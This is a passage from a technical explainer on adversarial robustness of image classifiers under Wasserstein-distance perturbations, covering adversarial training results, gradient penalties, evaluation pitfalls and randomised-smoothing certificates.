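Wong and colleagues trained classifiers on images perturbed by a shortened version of their attack, with at most 50 gradient steps. For each CIFAR-10 image, the attack started at a radius of 0.01 and increased it by 50% every five steps, up to 0.38, until the classifier made a mistake. The training step then used that perturbed image. On MNIST, the radius ran from 0.1 to 2.1. They varied the radius to avoid a "robustness cliff", where a classifier trained at one radius fails as soon as an attacker goes slightly beyond it. Stopping at the first mistake also avoids training on perturbations too large for the classifier to learn to resist.

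A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against Wasserstein perturbations correctly classified 76% of images attacked at a radius of 0.1, compared with 3% for a standard classifier. The training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 94.7% to 80.7%. On MNIST, it reduced that accuracy only from 98.9% to 97.0%, and the attack could no longer push accuracy down to zero.

These results depended on the attack being weak. When Hu and colleagues ran their stronger attack on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, its accuracy at a radius they label "100" was 20%, compared with 82% under the 2019 attack.

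Hu and colleagues multiply each radius by the number of pixels, so that label has to be converted. For MNIST, 100 means 100/784 ≈ 0.13. For CIFAR-10, the pixel count could be 1,024 or 3,072, depending on whether it includes the three colour channels. Their distance also adds up three separately scaled channels, which makes it about three times as large as Wong and colleagues' distance. A CIFAR-10 radius of 100 could therefore correspond to anything from 0.01 to 0.1 on the 2019 scale.

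The results for the old attack suggest the lower end of the range. Wong and colleagues report 76% accuracy at 0.1, and Hu and colleagues get 77% with the same attack at 1,000. If 1,000 corresponds to about 0.1, then 100 is about 0.01, and the stronger attack reduces the 76% to roughly zero. Under the conversion most favourable to the classifier, the stronger attack reduces it to 20%.

### Retraining with stronger attacks

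Wu and colleagues trained new classifiers with their Frank-Wolfe attack, which they chose for its speed. They used a fixed radius of 0.3 and up to 40 search steps per image on MNIST, and a fixed radius of 0.005 and up to 30 steps on CIFAR-10. They then tested these classifiers, and the ones Wong and colleagues had released, with the projected Sinkhorn, dual projection and Frank-Wolfe attacks. The table shows the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks. The radii here are on the 2019 scale.

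| Test | Standard training | Trained on the 2019 attack | Trained on Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unaltered | 98.9% | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| MNIST, radius 0.1 | 63.4% | 1.1% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, radius 0.3 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 80.2% |
| MNIST, radius 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 94.8% | 81.7% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.001 | 30.3% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.003 | 5.6% | 55.5% | 67.0% |
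| CIFAR-10, radius 0.005 | 3.4% | 41.2% | 56.8% |

Surprisingly, training on the 2019 attack left the MNIST classifier far more vulnerable than no adversarial training at all, with only 1.1% accuracy at a radius of 0.1. Wu and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to that attack. One possible explanation is that the heavily regularised attack mostly produced blurred outlines, so the classifier learned to cope with those and came to rely on details that a few well-placed specks can destroy. On CIFAR-10, training on the 2019 attack raised accuracy at a radius of 0.005 from 3.4% to 41.2%, and training on the stronger attack added another 16 points.

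The new figures are also only upper limits on robust accuracy, because a better search might find more errors. Dual projection, which was not used in training, found more errors than Frank-Wolfe at the largest radii. At a radius of 0.5 on MNIST, accuracy was 59.7% under dual projection and 66.8% under Frank-Wolfe. The CIFAR-10 results cover only very small balls, with a twentieth of the radius at which Wong and colleagues reported 76% accuracy.

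Going further may be difficult. When Wu and colleagues tried to train on MNIST at a radius of 0.4 or 0.5, the training collapsed.

Hu and colleagues also retrained classifiers with their own attack. At their radius of 100, accuracy rose from 39% to 81% on MNIST and from 20% to 52% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 92.8% and 84.4%, respectively. At large radii, the new classifiers did worse than the old ones against the 2019 attack, even with bigger networks. Hu and colleagues suspect that the old classifiers had overfitted to the weaker attack.

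On CIFAR-10, the retrained classifier's accuracy then stops falling and stays at 43% at radii of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. True robust accuracy must eventually fall as the radius grows, because a large enough ball contains pictures of other classes. The same attack reduced the older classifier's accuracy to 0% at a radius of 1,000. Most likely the search gets stuck on the retrained classifier, and a different attack would find more errors at the larger radii.

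Computing time is one reason for these limits. Testing the retrained CIFAR-10 classifier took 4.9 hours on one graphics processor, and training needs many more attacks than testing does. Hu and colleagues therefore let the projections stop earlier during training, which left some images outside the ball. The flow attack by Wegel and colleagues would be fast enough to make longer training practical, but they did not train a classifier with it, and the experience with the 2019 attack is a reason for caution about training on a weak attack.

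### Infinity-norm training does nearly as well

Wong and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained for provable robustness to infinity-norm changes of up to 2/255, but not on Wasserstein perturbations. This smaller network had only 66% accuracy on unaltered images, but kept 61% under the Wasserstein attack at a radius of 0.1. The classifier trained on Wasserstein perturbations also lost about five percentage points. On MNIST, a similar infinity-norm classifier withstood larger perturbations than a standard one, though the attack eventually reduced its accuracy to zero.

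The 2019 attack was weak, so the 61% could have been misleading. Wang and colleagues provide a better test because they used the dual projection attack from Wu and colleagues, at a radius of 0.005. It fooled a standard CIFAR-10 classifier 97.3% of the time, but only 38.2% of the time after ordinary pixel-norm adversarial training.

The attack therefore failed on about 62% of the images. The classifier that Wu and colleagues trained on Wasserstein perturbations withstood the attack on 56.8% of all test images, or 69% of those it classified correctly before the attack. Which classifier looks better depends on whether Wang and colleagues counted all images or only the correctly classified ones. The comparison is rough because the networks also differ, but a large advantage from Wasserstein training seems unlikely.

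The transfer likely occurs because infinity-norm training makes the classifier less sensitive to each pixel. When an attacker moves mass from one pixel to its neighbour, the loss changes only by the difference between the two pixels' effects, which is small if both effects are small.

Results on larger photographs are less encouraging. On ImageNet, the Wasserstein attack fooled standard classifiers at least 98% of the time and those trained against pixel-norm perturbations 74% to 84% of the time. Wang and colleagues trained these pixel-norm classifiers with fast, approximate methods. On a ten-class subset, where the full method was feasible, one network's accuracy was 69.2% on unaltered images and 54.4% under the Wasserstein attack, compared with 0% for a standard network under the same attack.

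They also trained classifiers on their own patch-based distance. Under the Wasserstein attack, one type of network scored 63.4%, ten points better than with pixel-norm training, but another scored 52.0%, slightly worse. Under the patch-based attack, the new classifiers scored only 5.4% and 6.0%, almost the same as with pixel-norm training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to using one image generator for all pictures during training to save time, while the attack fits a separate generator to each picture.

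### Shifts, rotations and blur

Hu and colleagues compared a standard classifier with their own Wasserstein-trained one on test images altered by ordinary shifts, rotations and blurs, which is the test that matters most for the original motivation. They applied the same change to every image, without searching for the worst case.

| Change | MNIST, standard | MNIST, Wasserstein-trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein-trained |
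|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift 5% | 97.8% | 91.2% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Shift 10% | 85.8% | 82.3% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Shift 20% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation 5° | 98.5% | 91.0% | 91.6% | 82.8% |
| Rotation 10° | 97.7% | 88.7% | 86.6% | 81.3% |
| Rotation 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur 3 | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| Blur 5 | 93.1% | 75.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
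| Blur 7 | 62.4% | 58.4% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

The Wasserstein-trained classifier is ahead in only five of the eighteen comparisons on changed images. It had almost no room to improve on shifted CIFAR-10 images, since the standard classifier loses barely a percentage point when the picture moves by a fifth of its width. This may be because standard training on CIFAR-10 commonly includes randomly shifted copies of the images. MNIST is a better test because a 20% shift halves the standard classifier's accuracy, and Wasserstein training improved accuracy under that shift by one point.

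Wasserstein training looks somewhat better against rotations on CIFAR-10. A 20-degree rotation lowers the standard classifier's accuracy by 31 points and the Wasserstein-trained classifier's by 14, so the Wasserstein-trained classifier ends up more accurate despite starting lower. But on MNIST, the same rotation hurts the Wasserstein-trained classifier more than the standard one.

Hu and colleagues consider blur on CIFAR-10 the only case in which the training was effective. For the weakest blur, the gain was from 35.1% to 69.5%. Blur resembles the short movements that fill a small Wasserstein ball. The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on pixel-norm noise. Such training might also make a classifier less dependent on fine detail, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the choice of distance.

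### Why the small balls miss small shifts

Shifting an isolated object by one pixel produces an image at a W1 distance of exactly 1 from the original, so the shifted image lies outside a ball of radius 0.1 or 0.005. The closest image to it within a radius of 0.1 is a blend of 90% of the original and 10% of the shifted copy. At a radius of 0.005, the blend contains only 0.5% of the shifted copy, and no pixel changes by more than about one of the 255 brightness steps in an image file.

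An attacker has no reason to use a Wasserstein budget of 0.005 to shift the image, because the same budget is enough to move all the brightness out of a few well-chosen pixels, which harms the classifier's accuracy far more. Adversarial training therefore trains the classifier on many images with these specks and hardly any shifted images.

A larger radius does not by itself change this. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues let the radius grow to 2.1, which is enough to shift a whole digit by two pixels. But the search makes whatever changes raise the loss, and nothing steers it towards moving all the strokes together.

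Hu and colleagues' results show that robustness to shifts has little to do with robustness to Wasserstein attacks. On MNIST, their classifier has 91.2% accuracy under the 5% shift, which has an average W1 distance of 1.0, but only 14% under their attack at nearly the same distance (800 on their scale). Anyone training against Wasserstein perturbations to protect a classifier from the shift would first have to solve the much harder problem of resisting the attack.

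### Larger radii or smoother movement?

One way forward that Hu and colleagues discuss is to defend against larger radii, which they expect would also make classifiers robust to natural changes. But a ball large enough to include shifts can also contain a different digit, as with the calculator-style 2 and 3, and a classifier that gives the same answer throughout the ball must then get one of them wrong. MNIST digits are about twice as tall, which roughly doubles the distance between a 2 and a 3 to a little over 1. A ball that includes one-pixel shifts might therefore just exclude the other digit, but a ball that includes two-pixel shifts would not.

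Photographs have the same problem. In an evenly grey 32-by-32 image at half brightness, a radius of 1 is enough to turn one seven-by-seven patch black and another, 20 pixels away, white, which could erase a small object.

The other way is to keep the radius large but require the movement to be smooth, as it is in a shift, a rotation or a lens distortion. The limit that Hu and colleagues suggest is on the variance of the movements in the transport plan:

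V = Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ |dᵢⱼ|² − |Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ|²

where dᵢⱼ is the displacement from pixel i to pixel j and the total mass is 1. The first term is the mean squared distance moved, and the second is the square of the average displacement. For a pure shift the two are equal and V is zero. For two given images, the smallest possible V is the squared W2 distance that remains after lining up their centres of mass.

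The limit on V is not convex, but in principle the attacker can avoid this problem by fixing the average displacement in advance. The second term is then a constant and the limit becomes linear, so the attacker could try several displacements in turn.

A more serious weakness is that V doesn't measure smoothness very well. Suppose the root-mean-square distance of an object's mass from its centre is about 12 pixels. Rotating the object by 5 degrees gives V ≈ 1.1. Moving scattered specks that make up 0.5% of the mass by one pixel gives V of at most 0.005. Any limit on V that allows the rotation therefore also allows the specks.

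Comparing the displacements of neighbouring pixels would distinguish the rotation from the specks. In the rotation, the displacements of adjacent pixels differ by less than a tenth of a pixel, while a speck moves a whole pixel and its neighbours stay where they are. Some earlier attacks already use this idea. Wu and colleagues describe one that moves pixels along a field of displacements and measures the perturbation by how much the field varies. They regard Wasserstein perturbations as a looser version of such spatial attacks, because a pixel's mass may also be split among several places.

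Training on pixel-norm perturbations does not reliably defend a classifier against smooth deformations. Wang and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifier, which was trained this way, against two attacks that deform the image. One succeeded 41.5% of the time and the other 97.4%. The sizes of the deformations aren't comparable, so the gap may be due more to the settings than to the attacks.

### Training on the changes themselves

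A much simpler method for shifts and rotations is to include them in the training data. This worked well for Engstrom and colleagues, even though they tested each image with the worst rotation and shift they could find, a harsher test than Hu and colleagues used.

The search is easy because a rotation with a shift has only three parameters, an angle and two distances. A transport plan for a CIFAR-10 image has up to 76,800 entries, even with five-by-five windows.

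Hu and colleagues agree that data augmentation works well for changes like these. They argue that a Wasserstein ball is useful because one doesn't need to know in advance which perturbations will occur. The blur result on CIFAR-10 gives this argument some support, because nobody added blurred photographs to the training set. But the classifier lost ten points of accuracy on unaltered images, and on shifted images it was less accurate than a standard classifier at every distance tested.

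## Can the geometry be built into the loss without searching for worst cases?

A gradient penalty doesn't need the attacks that make adversarial training slow. It adds a term to the loss that grows with the classifier's sensitivity to small changes in the image, and computing it only takes the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. Each way of combining those derivatives into one number corresponds to a way of measuring perturbations. *Wasserstein Diffusion Tikhonov Regularization* (Lin, Dukler and colleagues, 2019) combines them in a way that matches W2. Its penalty takes little more computation than a Euclidean one and did better on CIFAR-10, but the attacks in that test were probably too weak to show how robust the classifier was.

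### A matrix for small changes

Let ξ be a small perturbation whose entries add up to zero, so that the total mass stays the same. For such changes, Lin and colleagues replace the transport problem with a formula:

W2(x, x + ξ)² ≈ ξᵀ L(x)⁻¹ ξ

L(x) is a table with one row and one column per pixel. The entry for two neighbouring pixels is minus their average brightness, the entry for two pixels that aren't neighbours is zero, and the diagonal entries make every row add up to zero. Mathematicians call this a weighted Laplacian. (Lin and colleagues also divide each brightness by the pixel's share of all connections, which matters mainly at the border of the frame.)

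*On a linearization of quadratic Wasserstein distance* derives the formula for continuous pictures. When a smooth picture changes slightly, all of its brightness moves a little, and the squared W2 distance adds up brightness times squared movement. To carry an amount δ through a place of brightness b, the brightness there has to move by δ/b, which adds b × (δ/b)² = δ²/b to the squared distance. The same flow therefore adds less in bright areas than in dark ones. The derivation assumes that the picture is nowhere black and that the change is a small fraction of the brightness at every point.

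Take a row of three pixels with brightness (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The average brightness is 0.4 for the first pair of neighbours and 0.2 for the second, so

L = [0.4, −0.4, 0; −0.4, 0.6, −0.2; 0, −0.2, 0.2]

The table shows what it costs to move 0.01 of the mass.

| Move | Squared Euclidean distance | Formula with L | Exact squared W2 on the pixel grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel to second | 0.0002 | 0.00025 | 0.01 |
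| Second pixel to third | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| First pixel to third | 0.0002 | 0.00075 | 0.02 |

Unlike Euclidean distance, the formula gives a larger value when mass moves farther. But its values are 20 to 40 times smaller than the exact ones, and this factor grows as the change shrinks, because halving the mass moved halves the exact value but cuts the formula's value to a quarter.

The reason is that W2 on a pixel grid grows with the square root of the mass moved, as it did with noise. *Gradient flows of the entropy for finite Markov chains* (Maas, 2011) shows that this makes W2 useless for calculus with small changes. It therefore constructs a new distance for networks of points, "similar to, but different from" W2, in which the penalty for moving mass between two points depends on how much is already there. The formula with L belongs to this family and approximates W2 for smooth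 pictures on a fine grid, but it does not approximate the W2 distance between two lists of pixels.

### From noise to a penalty

Lin and colleagues derive their penalty by considering the effect of training on noisy copies of each image. The noise has mean zero and covariance matrix η² L(x), where η sets its strength. Such noise can be produced by moving a random amount of brightness between each pair of neighbouring pixels, with a variance of η² times the pair's average brightness. This keeps the total brightness constant and adds more noise to bright areas than to dark ones. The noise may make a black pixel's brightness negative, so the theory assumes that every pixel is above zero.

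Suppose that the classifier has a single output f(x). Let g be the list of its derivatives with respect to the pixels and H the table of its second derivatives. The average loss over the noise then follows in three steps:

1. The noise changes the output by about gᵀξ + ½ ξᵀHξ.
2. A change of d in the output changes the loss by about ℓ′d + ½ ℓ″d², where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output.
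3. Averaged over the noise, gᵀξ is zero, (gᵀξ)² is η² gᵀLg, and ξᵀHξ is η² times the sum of all products LᵢⱼHᵢⱼ.

Putting these together gives

average noisy loss ≈ clean loss + ½ η² × [ ℓ″ × gᵀLg + ℓ′ × Δf ]

Here gᵀLg is the squared Wasserstein gradient norm, and Δf is the sum from step 3 without the factor η². In the full theory, Δf is the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which has another term for how the geometry varies across images. Lin and colleagues note that a different reference measure removes this term.

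The model for this calculation is a result for Euclidean noise by Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. If the noise at each pixel is independent and equally strong, L becomes the identity matrix. The first term is then the sum of the squared derivatives, and the second contains the sum of the second derivatives along each pixel. (A Tikhonov regulariser is a penalty on squared derivatives.)

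Bishop drops the second term, and so do Lin and colleagues, but for different reasons. Bishop points out that the term has no lower limit, so minimising it directly could lead to ever stronger curvature. The term also doesn't matter close to the best solution. A network that minimises the squared error predicts the average of the correct answers for each input, so the errors that multiply the second derivatives average to zero, though individual errors can be large.

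Lin and colleagues argue that ℓ′ is zero for every training image once the classifier labels them all correctly. The argument works for squared error, where ℓ′ is twice the error and ℓ″ stays at 2, but is less convincing for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. When a two-class classifier assigns 99% probability to the correct answer, ℓ′ with respect to the score is −0.01 and ℓ″ is 0.0099. Both terms shrink at the same rate, so a small training error doesn't justify dropping the ℓ′ term and keeping the ℓ″ term.

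In the experiments, the penalty isn't quite either term. Lin and colleagues add η² × gᵀLg to the loss with g now standing for the derivatives of the *loss* instead of the output. There is a better argument for this version than the one from noise. Among all perturbations with ξᵀL⁻¹ξ ≤ ε², the largest increase in the loss, to a first approximation, is

ε × √(gᵀLg)

and the perturbation that achieves it is proportional to Lg. The penalty therefore measures the damage an attacker could do with a small budget, and no search is necessary because the worst direction has a formula. The approximation treats the loss as a straight line, so it becomes unreliable at larger radii, where an attack that takes many steps can follow the curve of the loss.

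### Which sensitivities does the penalty punish?

Written out, the penalty is a sum over pairs of neighbouring pixels:

gᵀLg = Σ over neighbours i, j of (gᵢ − gⱼ)² × (xᵢ + xⱼ)/2

If the loss responds in the same way to two neighbouring pixels, moving brightness between them doesn't change the loss, so the pair adds nothing to the sum. For the three-pixel row, the sum is 0.4 × (g₁ − g₂)² + 0.2 × (g₂ − g₃)². The table compares it with the Euclidean penalty, which is the same for every image.

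| Derivatives of the loss | Wasserstein, image (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Wasserstein, image (1, 0, 0) | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 2.4 | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 10) | 20 | 0 | 100 |

The classifier in the first row reacts to overall brightness. Its Wasserstein penalty is zero however strongly it reacts, because brightening every pixel by the same amount changes the total mass, which the geometry does not allow. The penalty in the third row, where the derivatives alternate, is four times as large as in the second, where they change gradually. An attacker can produce fine patterns with little W2 distance, so the penalty falls mainly on classifiers that respond to them.

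In the last row, the classifier is extremely sensitive to the third pixel. The penalty for this is zero in the image (1, 0, 0), because the third pixel can only receive brightness from the second, which is black. Any two neighbouring black pixels likewise add nothing to the penalty, so on MNIST it leaves out most of the image. A perturbation measured with a pixel norm can brighten black pixels directly, and the penalty doesn't protect against that. There is still some penalty at the border of a black region, because Lin and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of the two brightnesses. It would be zero there too with the logarithmic or geometric mean, which Maas gives as examples.

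The gap for overall brightness is easy to close by adding a constant α to every entry of L, as an earlier paper by the same four authors suggests. This adds α × (Σ gᵢ)² to the penalty, or 9α in the first row. *Wasserstein geometry of nonnegative measures on finite Markov chains I* (2026) has since developed a full theory of distances on networks where mass can appear and disappear as well as move, though not for classifiers.

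The penalty takes little compute because it uses L and never its inverse. For a 32 by 32 channel with four neighbours per pixel, L has about 5,000 nonzero entries, while its inverse has about a million. The program doesn't need to store L. For each direction, it uses one small filter to subtract neighbouring derivatives and another to average neighbouring brightness, then squares the first result, multiplies it by the second and adds up the products.

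Lin and colleagues, however, connect each pixel to all others within a radius of 2, 4, 6 or 8, not only to adjacent ones, and give all connections the same weight. At a radius of 8, moving brightness by eight pixels therefore counts as the same distance as moving it by one. If the radius covered an entire evenly lit image, the penalty would be proportional to Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)², where ḡ is the average derivative. This is the Euclidean penalty without its brightness part, and it doesn't depend on pixel positions. The larger radii are therefore a compromise between Wasserstein and Euclidean geometry.

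### The same penalty in image generators

The penalty comes from *Wasserstein of Wasserstein Loss for Learning Generative Models* (Dukler, Li and colleagues, 2019), a paper on image generators. In a Wasserstein GAN, the gradient penalty applies to the network that scores the images. *Banach Wasserstein GAN* (2018) had pointed out that penalising the Euclidean length of the gradient amounts to choosing Euclidean distance as the ground metric.

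Dukler and colleagues made W2 between images the ground cost by replacing the Euclidean length in the penalty with √(gᵀLg). This avoids solving the thousands of transport problems per training step that computing W2 directly would require. Training times with the old and new penalties differed by less than 10%.

The generated images were no better, with similar Fréchet inception distances for both methods, but the judging network behaved differently. Dukler and colleagues moved a CIFAR-10 photograph downwards one pixel at a time. With the Euclidean penalty, the network's output jumped between "real" and "fake" within the first two pixels, while with the new penalty it changed gradually. The pattern was the same in every image they tried. The new network's output also changed relatively little when they set 15% of the pixels to random extremes. These results suggested that a classifier trained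 with the penalty might also cope better with shifts and noise.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Lin and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 three times, once without a penalty, once with the Euclidean penalty and once with the Wasserstein penalty. They used no shifted or mirrored copies of the training images. The first attack in the table takes a single step that moves every pixel value up or down by the full radius, whichever raises the loss. The iterated attack takes 20 smaller steps of 2/255 within its radius. The figures are error rates, so lower is better.

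| Test images | No penalty | Euclidean | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 16.3% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Single step, radius 8/255 | 82.2% | 31.1% | 30.2% |
| Single step, radius 25/255 | 89.7% | 66.8% | 44.3% |
| Iterated, radius 8/255 | 90.2% | 40.1% | 32.1% |

Under the iterated attack, adding a penalty lowers the error by 50 points, and choosing the Wasserstein version lowers it by another eight. Neither penalty made the classifier worse on unaltered images, whereas adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on them by several points.

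It is surprising that the Wasserstein penalty helps here, because the attacks are limited in the infinity-norm, which permits brightening the whole picture, and the penalty doesn't punish sensitivity to that at all. One possible explanation is that the derivatives of an ordinary network mostly vary from pixel to pixel, so the penalty covers nearly all of the sensitivity an attacker would use. Another is that the attack failed to find the weaknesses that the penalty doesn't address.

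Lin and colleagues also tested shifts by moving each of 1,000 test images step by step across the frame, filling the gap with padding, and counting how often the predicted class changed.

| Direction | No penalty | Euclidean | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 10.0 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Vertical | 9.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |

This is the more convincing result because it doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. As a picture slides across the frame, the predicted class changes about one and a half fewer times in each direction with the Wasserstein penalty than with the Euclidean one. It still changes six to eight times, though, so the classifier isn't robust. The number of changes also doesn't measure accuracy, since a classifier that always predicts the same wrong class has none.

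The baseline is also weak. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 84%, compared with 95% for Hu and colleagues' standard classifier. Shifting the images barely affected that classifier. Lin and colleagues left shifted images out of the training data to isolate the effect of the penalty, so it isn't known whether the penalty adds any benefit when training includes shifted images.

These results all come from one small network and one dataset, and the tables don't show the spread across repeated training runs. Lin and colleagues chose the settings by grid search, and the Wasserstein penalty has an extra setting, the radius, so it had more chances to do well. They describe the experiments as preliminary.

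### Was the attack too weak?

An error of 32.1% under the iterated attack means an accuracy of 67.9%, which would have been unusually high for the time. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and ran it on 49 published deterministic classifiers. On CIFAR-10 at about the same radius, the original adversarial training from 2018 reached 44.0% accuracy, TRADES, a popular variant, reached 53.1%, and the best classifier, which had used additional training data, reached 59.5%. Lin and colleagues' small network, which never saw an attacked image in training, would have beaten them all by at least eight points.

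Some other classifiers with similar reported accuracy scored far lower in the same test. One fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9% and another from 68.7% to 36.5%. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy by more than ten points in 13 of the 49 cases.

Another warning sign in Lin and colleagues' own table is that the iterated attack left the undefended network with an accuracy of 9.85%, about what random guessing among ten classes would give. A successful attack should push accuracy well below that, because it deliberately moves each image away from its correct class. In the ImageNet tests in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024), a ten-step attack at half the radius left undefended networks with an accuracy below 3%, and AutoAttack left them with 0%.

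A penalty on the loss gradient could also mislead a gradient attack, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 points in a two-class problem. If the network multiplies all its scores by ten, every decision stays the same, so it is exactly as robust as before, but the loss gradient becomes more than 10¹⁸ times smaller. This lowers the penalty and leaves the attack with almost no gradient to follow.

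Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 classifier built by other researchers. Rounding made its gradient zero at nearly every pixel, so the usual attack failed until they divided the classifier's scores by a constant. An attack that used cross-entropy left the classifier with 79.7% accuracy, while the full set of attacks reduced it to 40.2%.

Nobody has shown that this happened to Lin and colleagues' network. They used weight decay, which discourages very large scores, and the shift test suggests that the penalty changed more than just the scale of the outputs. But the 67.9% is most likely too high. The eight-point lead over the Euclidean penalty is also uncertain, because a weak attack can fail more often against one network than another.

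### Later tests of gradient penalties

Gradient penalties as a class have performed better than these doubts might suggest. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reported that they can compete with adversarial training on ImageNet, and that the robustness did not come from hidden gradients. But other early studies found them clearly inferior.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain part of the disagreement. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. When they trained a ResNet-50 with a gradient penalty, the version with ReLU barely became more robust and lost much of its accuracy on clean images. With a smooth activation function, the same network did about as well as with adversarial training. Lin and colleagues had used softplus, which is smooth.

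With a larger network on ImageNet, the penalty came close to adversarial training even under AutoAttack.

| Training | Unaltered | Radius 1/255 | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The gap grows with the radius, as expected if the penalty only describes the loss close to the original image. A training step took 1.8 seconds with the penalty, 2.9 with adversarial training and 0.7 with neither. Most of the extra time for the penalty goes into differentiating the gradient, which the Wasserstein version also requires.

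Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised the sum of the absolute derivatives, Σ |gᵢ|. This suits the attack they tested against, because changing each pixel by up to ε can raise the loss by at most ε × Σ |gᵢ|, to a first approximation. By the same reasoning, Lin and colleagues' penalty may not work well against the Wasserstein attacks of Wong, Wu and others, which use W1. An attacker with a very small W1 budget gains most by moving mass between the two pixels with the largest difference in derivatives per unit of distance. A penalty suited to this attack would be that largest difference per unit of distance, whereas Lin and colleagues' penalty, gᵀLg, adds up squared differences over the whole image.

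Classifiers with similar penalties under Lin and colleagues' formula can differ greatly in how much a W1 attacker gains. Consider an evenly lit 32 by 32 image with four neighbours per pixel. One classifier responds to a faint checkerboard, so the derivatives of any two neighbours differ by 1. Another responds to a single pixel in the middle, whose derivative differs from those around it by 22. The two penalties are about the same, but the attacker gains 22 times as much from the second classifier for each unit of mass moved. The stronger Wasserstein attacks produce scattered specks of the kind the second classifier responds to.

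Lin and colleagues didn't run a Wasserstein attack, and no later work seems to have tested their penalty against one or against AutoAttack. Both tests would take little compute for a network of this size.

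## Can robustness within a Wasserstein ball be guaranteed?

It can, but so far only within very small balls. The first certificates for Wasserstein distance, from 2019, cover about a fiftieth of a one-pixel shift on MNIST and far less on CIFAR-10. Other certificates cover shifts of several pixels and rotations of many degrees, but they bound the shift or angle directly rather than the Wasserstein distance.

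A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust, because a stronger attack may succeed, as happened with the classifiers of Wong and colleagues. A certificate proves that no image in the ball changes the classifier's prediction, including images that no attack has found. The share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit.

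### Why pixel intervals fail

Many certification methods start with an interval for each pixel, from its lowest to its highest value in the ball. They use these intervals to compute a range for every number in the network's next layer, then the layer after that, up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the network classifies every image in the ball correctly.

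This works well for the infinity-norm, where the intervals describe the ball exactly because every pixel can change by the full radius at once.

Wong and colleagues found that the intervals are useless for a Wasserstein ball, because even a small ball contains images in which one pixel has lost all its mass to its neighbours or gained all of theirs. An average MNIST digit has about as much brightness as 100 white pixels, so each white pixel holds about 1% of the mass. A radius of 0.01 is enough to move all of a white pixel's mass to the next pixel. At a radius of 0.1, a pixel can receive that 1% from ten pixels away, so nearly every pixel near the digit gets an interval from black to white.

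The intervals allow all these changes together, even though the ball doesn't. They include an all-black image, an all-white one and every other digit, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label. Wong and colleagues concluded that certificates for Wasserstein balls would need fundamentally new techniques.

### From transport plans to flows

Levine and Feizi (2019) found a way around the problem in *Wasserstein Smoothing*. They describe a change to an image by its flows, the amounts of mass that move between adjacent pixels, with the sign of each flow giving its direction. Wegel and colleagues later used the same flows in their attack.

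In a single row of pixels, the flow across each border is the difference between the two images' running totals at that point, so the flows add up to the W1 distance.

In two dimensions, different flows can produce the same image. Mass can travel from the top left of a two-by-two square to the bottom right through either of the other two pixels. It can also circulate around the square, which adds to the total flow without changing any pixel. Levine and Feizi prove that the smallest total flow, ignoring signs, equals the W1 distance when the ground cost is city-block distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps between pixels.

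The sum of the flows' absolute values is their 1-norm, so any guarantee for the 1-norm of the flows is also a guarantee in Wasserstein distance. Methods for certifying robustness in the 1-norm already existed.

Wong and colleagues use straight-line distance as the ground cost, so a diagonal step has length 1.41 instead of the 2 it has under city-block distance. City-block distance is at most √2 times straight-line distance, so Levine and Feizi divide their certified radii by √2 to convert them to straight-line distance.

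### Voting on noisy copies

The method for the 1-norm is randomised smoothing, which replaces a classifier's answer with a vote over many noisy copies of the image. Levine and Feizi add the noise to the flows:

1. Scale the image to a total mass of 1.
2. Draw a random flow for every pair of adjacent pixels and apply these flows to the image. The draws come from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with standard deviation σ.
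3. Classify the noisy copy with a network trained on such copies.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times to find the most common class, then 10,000 more times to estimate how often that class wins.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy of image x gets the most common class, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The theorem is that if

p_A ≥ e^(2√2 ρ/σ) × p_B

then no other class overtakes A for any image within a W1 distance of ρ from x, with city-block ground cost.

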